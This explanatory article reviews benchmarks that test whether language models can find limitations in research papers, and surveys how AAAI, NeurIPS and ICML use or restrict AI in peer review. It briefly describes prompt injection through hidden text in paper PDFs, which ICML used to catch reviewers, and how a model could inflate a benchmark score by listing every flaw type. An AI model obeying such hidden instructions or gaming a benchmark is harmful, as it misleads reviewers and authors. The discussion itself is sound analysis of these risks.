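To test whether a model can find omissions, researchers need papers with known omissions. In *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) created such papers for a benchmark called LimitGen, starting from 500 good language-research papers from spring 2024. Experts decided which of 11 kinds of flaw suited each paper, and GPT-4o edited the text to create the flaw, for instance by removing a comparison with a rival method or substituting an unsuitable dataset. After people checked the results, 1,000 flawed versions remained.

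Each model received an aspect of the paper to examine, such as experimental design, and could name three limitations. It succeeded if one of them was of the right kind. GPT-4o also rated how specific and relevant the answer was on a scale from 0 (a miss) to 5.

| | Found the flaw | With related papers to consult | Average rating, without related papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 86% | – | 3.5 |
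| Several GPT-4o mini agents | 68% | 78% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 48% | 1.2 |

The gap between people and GPT-4o was larger in the ratings than in the success rates. Counting only the flaws they found, people averaged about 4.1 and GPT-4o about 2.6, so the model often named the right kind of problem without saying much about it.

A model could also inflate its success rate without reading the paper. Three of the four aspects contain only two or three kinds of flaw, so the model could name every kind each time. GPT-4o probably didn't do this, since its success rate was 52%, but a system tuned to the benchmark might.

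A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, because an edited paper can contradict itself. Xu and colleagues therefore built a second test set from the weaknesses that human reviewers had listed for 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The limitations GPT-4o listed overlapped with the reviewers' by 16%, measured as the shared points divided by all the points in both lists. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much one human reviewer's list overlaps with the others', which the study doesn't report.

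In a small test outside language research, GPT-4o found 31% of planted flaws in biomedical papers. The main results may not apply to medical papers. All the models in the table are from 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do.

### Comparing models with authors and reviewers

Another way to test a model is to remove a paper's limitations section, have the model write a new one, and count how many of the known limitations it covers. *BAGELS* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) did this with papers from ACL, NeurIPS and the journal *PeerJ*. For many NeurIPS papers, the known limitations came from the public reviews as well as the authors. Including the reviews makes the test more relevant to omissions, since a model that only matches the authors has found nothing they left out. GPT-4o mini covered 49% of the combined list when it read the whole paper.

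GPT-4o mini had also extracted the known limitations and judged which ones matched, so its biases could have affected every stage, as Al Azher and colleagues acknowledge. Human annotators agreed closely with the model's judgements on 200 pairs, which suggests the matching was reliable. The paper swaps the definitions of false positives and false negatives, but this doesn't change the F1 score.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) then divided the work among several agents. One extracts limitations the authors mention, one looks for faults in the method, one acts as a reviewer, and one consults related papers. A final agent merges their lists. With this system, GPT-4o mini's coverage rose from 49% to 65%.

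Some of that gain may not be real. The 49% comes from *BAGELS*, which used NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, while the new study used papers from 2022 and 2023. The related papers also include later ones that cite the paper under test. These later papers may contain the criticism the system is supposed to find, and reviewers don't have them at submission.

A deeper problem is that the scoring counts only how many known limitations a system covers, so a system can raise its score by writing a longer list. Al Azher and colleagues defend this by rightly pointing out that a limitation missing from the known list may still be valid. But while Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 66% of the known limitations with three agents, slightly more than GPT-4o mini at its best, only 37% of the limitations it wrote matched a known one. Some of the rest may be valid, but an author would have to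 read them all to find out which.

*CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke and colleagues, 2026) deals with this better by checking whether the human comments were complete and correct. The researchers collected 3,900 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS with their reviews and sorted the comments into 23 topics. On average, a single reviewer covered about five topics, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered about nine. The researchers therefore scored a model only on topics that the human reviewers had discussed. Where reviewers disagreed with each other or with the paper's authors, the researchers dropped the comments that the meta-review contradicted.

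GPT-5.2 scored higher than a single human reviewer on correctness (3.9 against 3.6 out of 5) and on the other four qualities tested, including thoroughness and clarity. It also covered a wider range of topics. However, 13 of the 18 models scored below the human reviewers on correctness. All 18 models occasionally commented on figures they had never received, but did so fewer than five times per 100 papers.

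The result for GPT-5.2 is encouraging but not conclusive. "Correct" here means that a comment agrees with the human comments that survived the filtering. Human annotators checked how the researchers had settled disputes between reviewers and authors, and agreed in 67% of cases overall but only 50% for rejected papers. The judge was GPT-5-Mini, from the same company as GPT-5.2, and may favour its style. Deng and colleagues also note that they did not test whether models can pick out the most critical problems, which matters most when an omission is serious. A model might list a missing experiment alongside nine trivial complaints, leaving the author to work out which one matters.

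### How conferences use AI in reviewing

The largest trial was at AAAI-26, where each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review received one clearly labelled AI review, all in less than a day. AI Agent Research Hub's *AI Review Pilot at AAAI-26* reports a cost of under $1 per paper. Humans made every decision, and according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content.

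*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, 2026) reports a survey in which authors and committee members preferred AI reviews to human ones on some qualities, including technical accuracy. The survey measures opinions, though, and a confident review can seem accurate when it isn't. The paper also reports that the AI system was much better than a simple LLM review at detecting scientific weaknesses. This comparison tests fault-finding more directly, but it doesn't show how the system compares with a careful human reviewer.

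NeurIPS took a more cautious approach in 2026. Its *AI Reviewing Experiment* includes only reviewers who agree to take part and papers whose authors consent. Some reviewers can use an approved LLM with little guidance, and others get more structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. If the groups are assigned at random, this design can separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of keener reviewers. Outside the experiment, main-track reviewers may not share a submission with an unapproved LLM. NeurIPS (2026) bans LLMs from reviewing altogether in its evaluations and datasets track.

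ICML 2026 had two policies on reviewers' use of LLMs. Policy A prohibited it, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use an LLM that protected privacy. Authors could insist on Policy A. ICML's *LLM Policy* explains that the conference assigned policies partly at random so that it could compare the outcomes.

Some reviewers broke the rules they had accepted. According to the LessWrong post *AI's latest casualty*, ICML caught 506 Policy A reviewers using LLMs, 51 in more than half their reviews, by adding hidden text to the PDFs that an LLM would read but a person would not see. Many of these reviewers were also authors, and ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 of their papers, about 2% of all submissions.

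### What can go wrong

Even a good model is likely to make many false accusations, because papers that hide a serious limitation are presumably much rarer than papers that don't. Suppose 1,000 of 20,000 submissions hide one. A model that finds 80% of these and wrongly accuses 10% of the other papers would make 800 correct accusations and 1,900 false ones, so about 70% of its accusations would be wrong.

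A reviewer who repeats a false accusation without checking it can do damage. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who insisted, in an apparently AI-written review, that a paper lacked key information it contained. The authors eventually withdrew the paper.

Confidentiality is a more manageable problem. A reviewer who pastes the X-ray paper into an ordinary consumer account might give unpublished work to a company that trains on it. AAAI used only services whose providers promised to keep submissions private and not to train on them. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* allows business subscriptions, consumer accounts that have opted out of training, and models that reviewers run themselves, though it calls this list an oversimplification.

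Authors may also start tailoring their papers to the AI systems that check them. NeurIPS prohibits prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in a paper to influence an LLM that reads it. ICML's trap for reviewers used a similar method, which shows that hidden text can work. A ban on prompt injection doesn't cover the subtler approach of rewording a weak passage until the model no longer flags it.

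Finally, authors might let a model write the limitations section. It can produce a plausible warning for almost any paper, such as that the test set may not be representative. But only the X-ray team knows that radiologists accepted fewer drafts for the older scanner, so a model couldn't report that without being told. The model might also invent a check that nobody did, much as GPT-4o invented hardware. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for every word, whatever tool they used.

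Some organisers now enforce limits on AI writing. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS (2026) decided to desk-reject 178 submissions (18.4%) under its policy on AI-written text. It asked for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The organisers used a commercial detector after testing it for false positives.

### The case for use before submission

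Most of these risks are smaller when authors run the model on their own paper. They know what they did, so they can quickly dismiss a false accusation. They also choose where to send the text, though the X-ray team would still have to keep patients' details out of it.

The model is most useful for asking questions that the authors then answer. The team could ask it for no more than three serious omissions, each with the passage concerned and a test that would settle the matter. A good reply would be:

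> The paper reports that radiologists accepted 92% of drafts, but not whether they examined the scan before reading the draft. If they read the draft first, they may have overlooked whatever it omitted. Have you compared the accepted drafts with reports by radiologists who had not seen the drafts?

The team has already done this for 100 accepted drafts. The model had no access to that information, but its question is a reason to include the result in the paper.

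AI reviews after submission could give authors more reason to report limitations. Suppose the team is tempted to leave out the lower acceptance rate on the older scanner. In the earlier example, three overloaded reviewers had a 14% chance of noticing an omission between them, and honesty was in the authors' interest only if that chance was above 25%. Adding an AI review with an independent 50% chance of noticing would raise the overall chance to 57%.

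Authors with access to a similar model can check in advance which limitations it finds. Some will then disclose those limitations, and others will reword the paper until the model no longer finds them. Organisers could make this harder by using a different model from the one they offer to authors, and by having a person confirm each serious omission before it counts against a paper.
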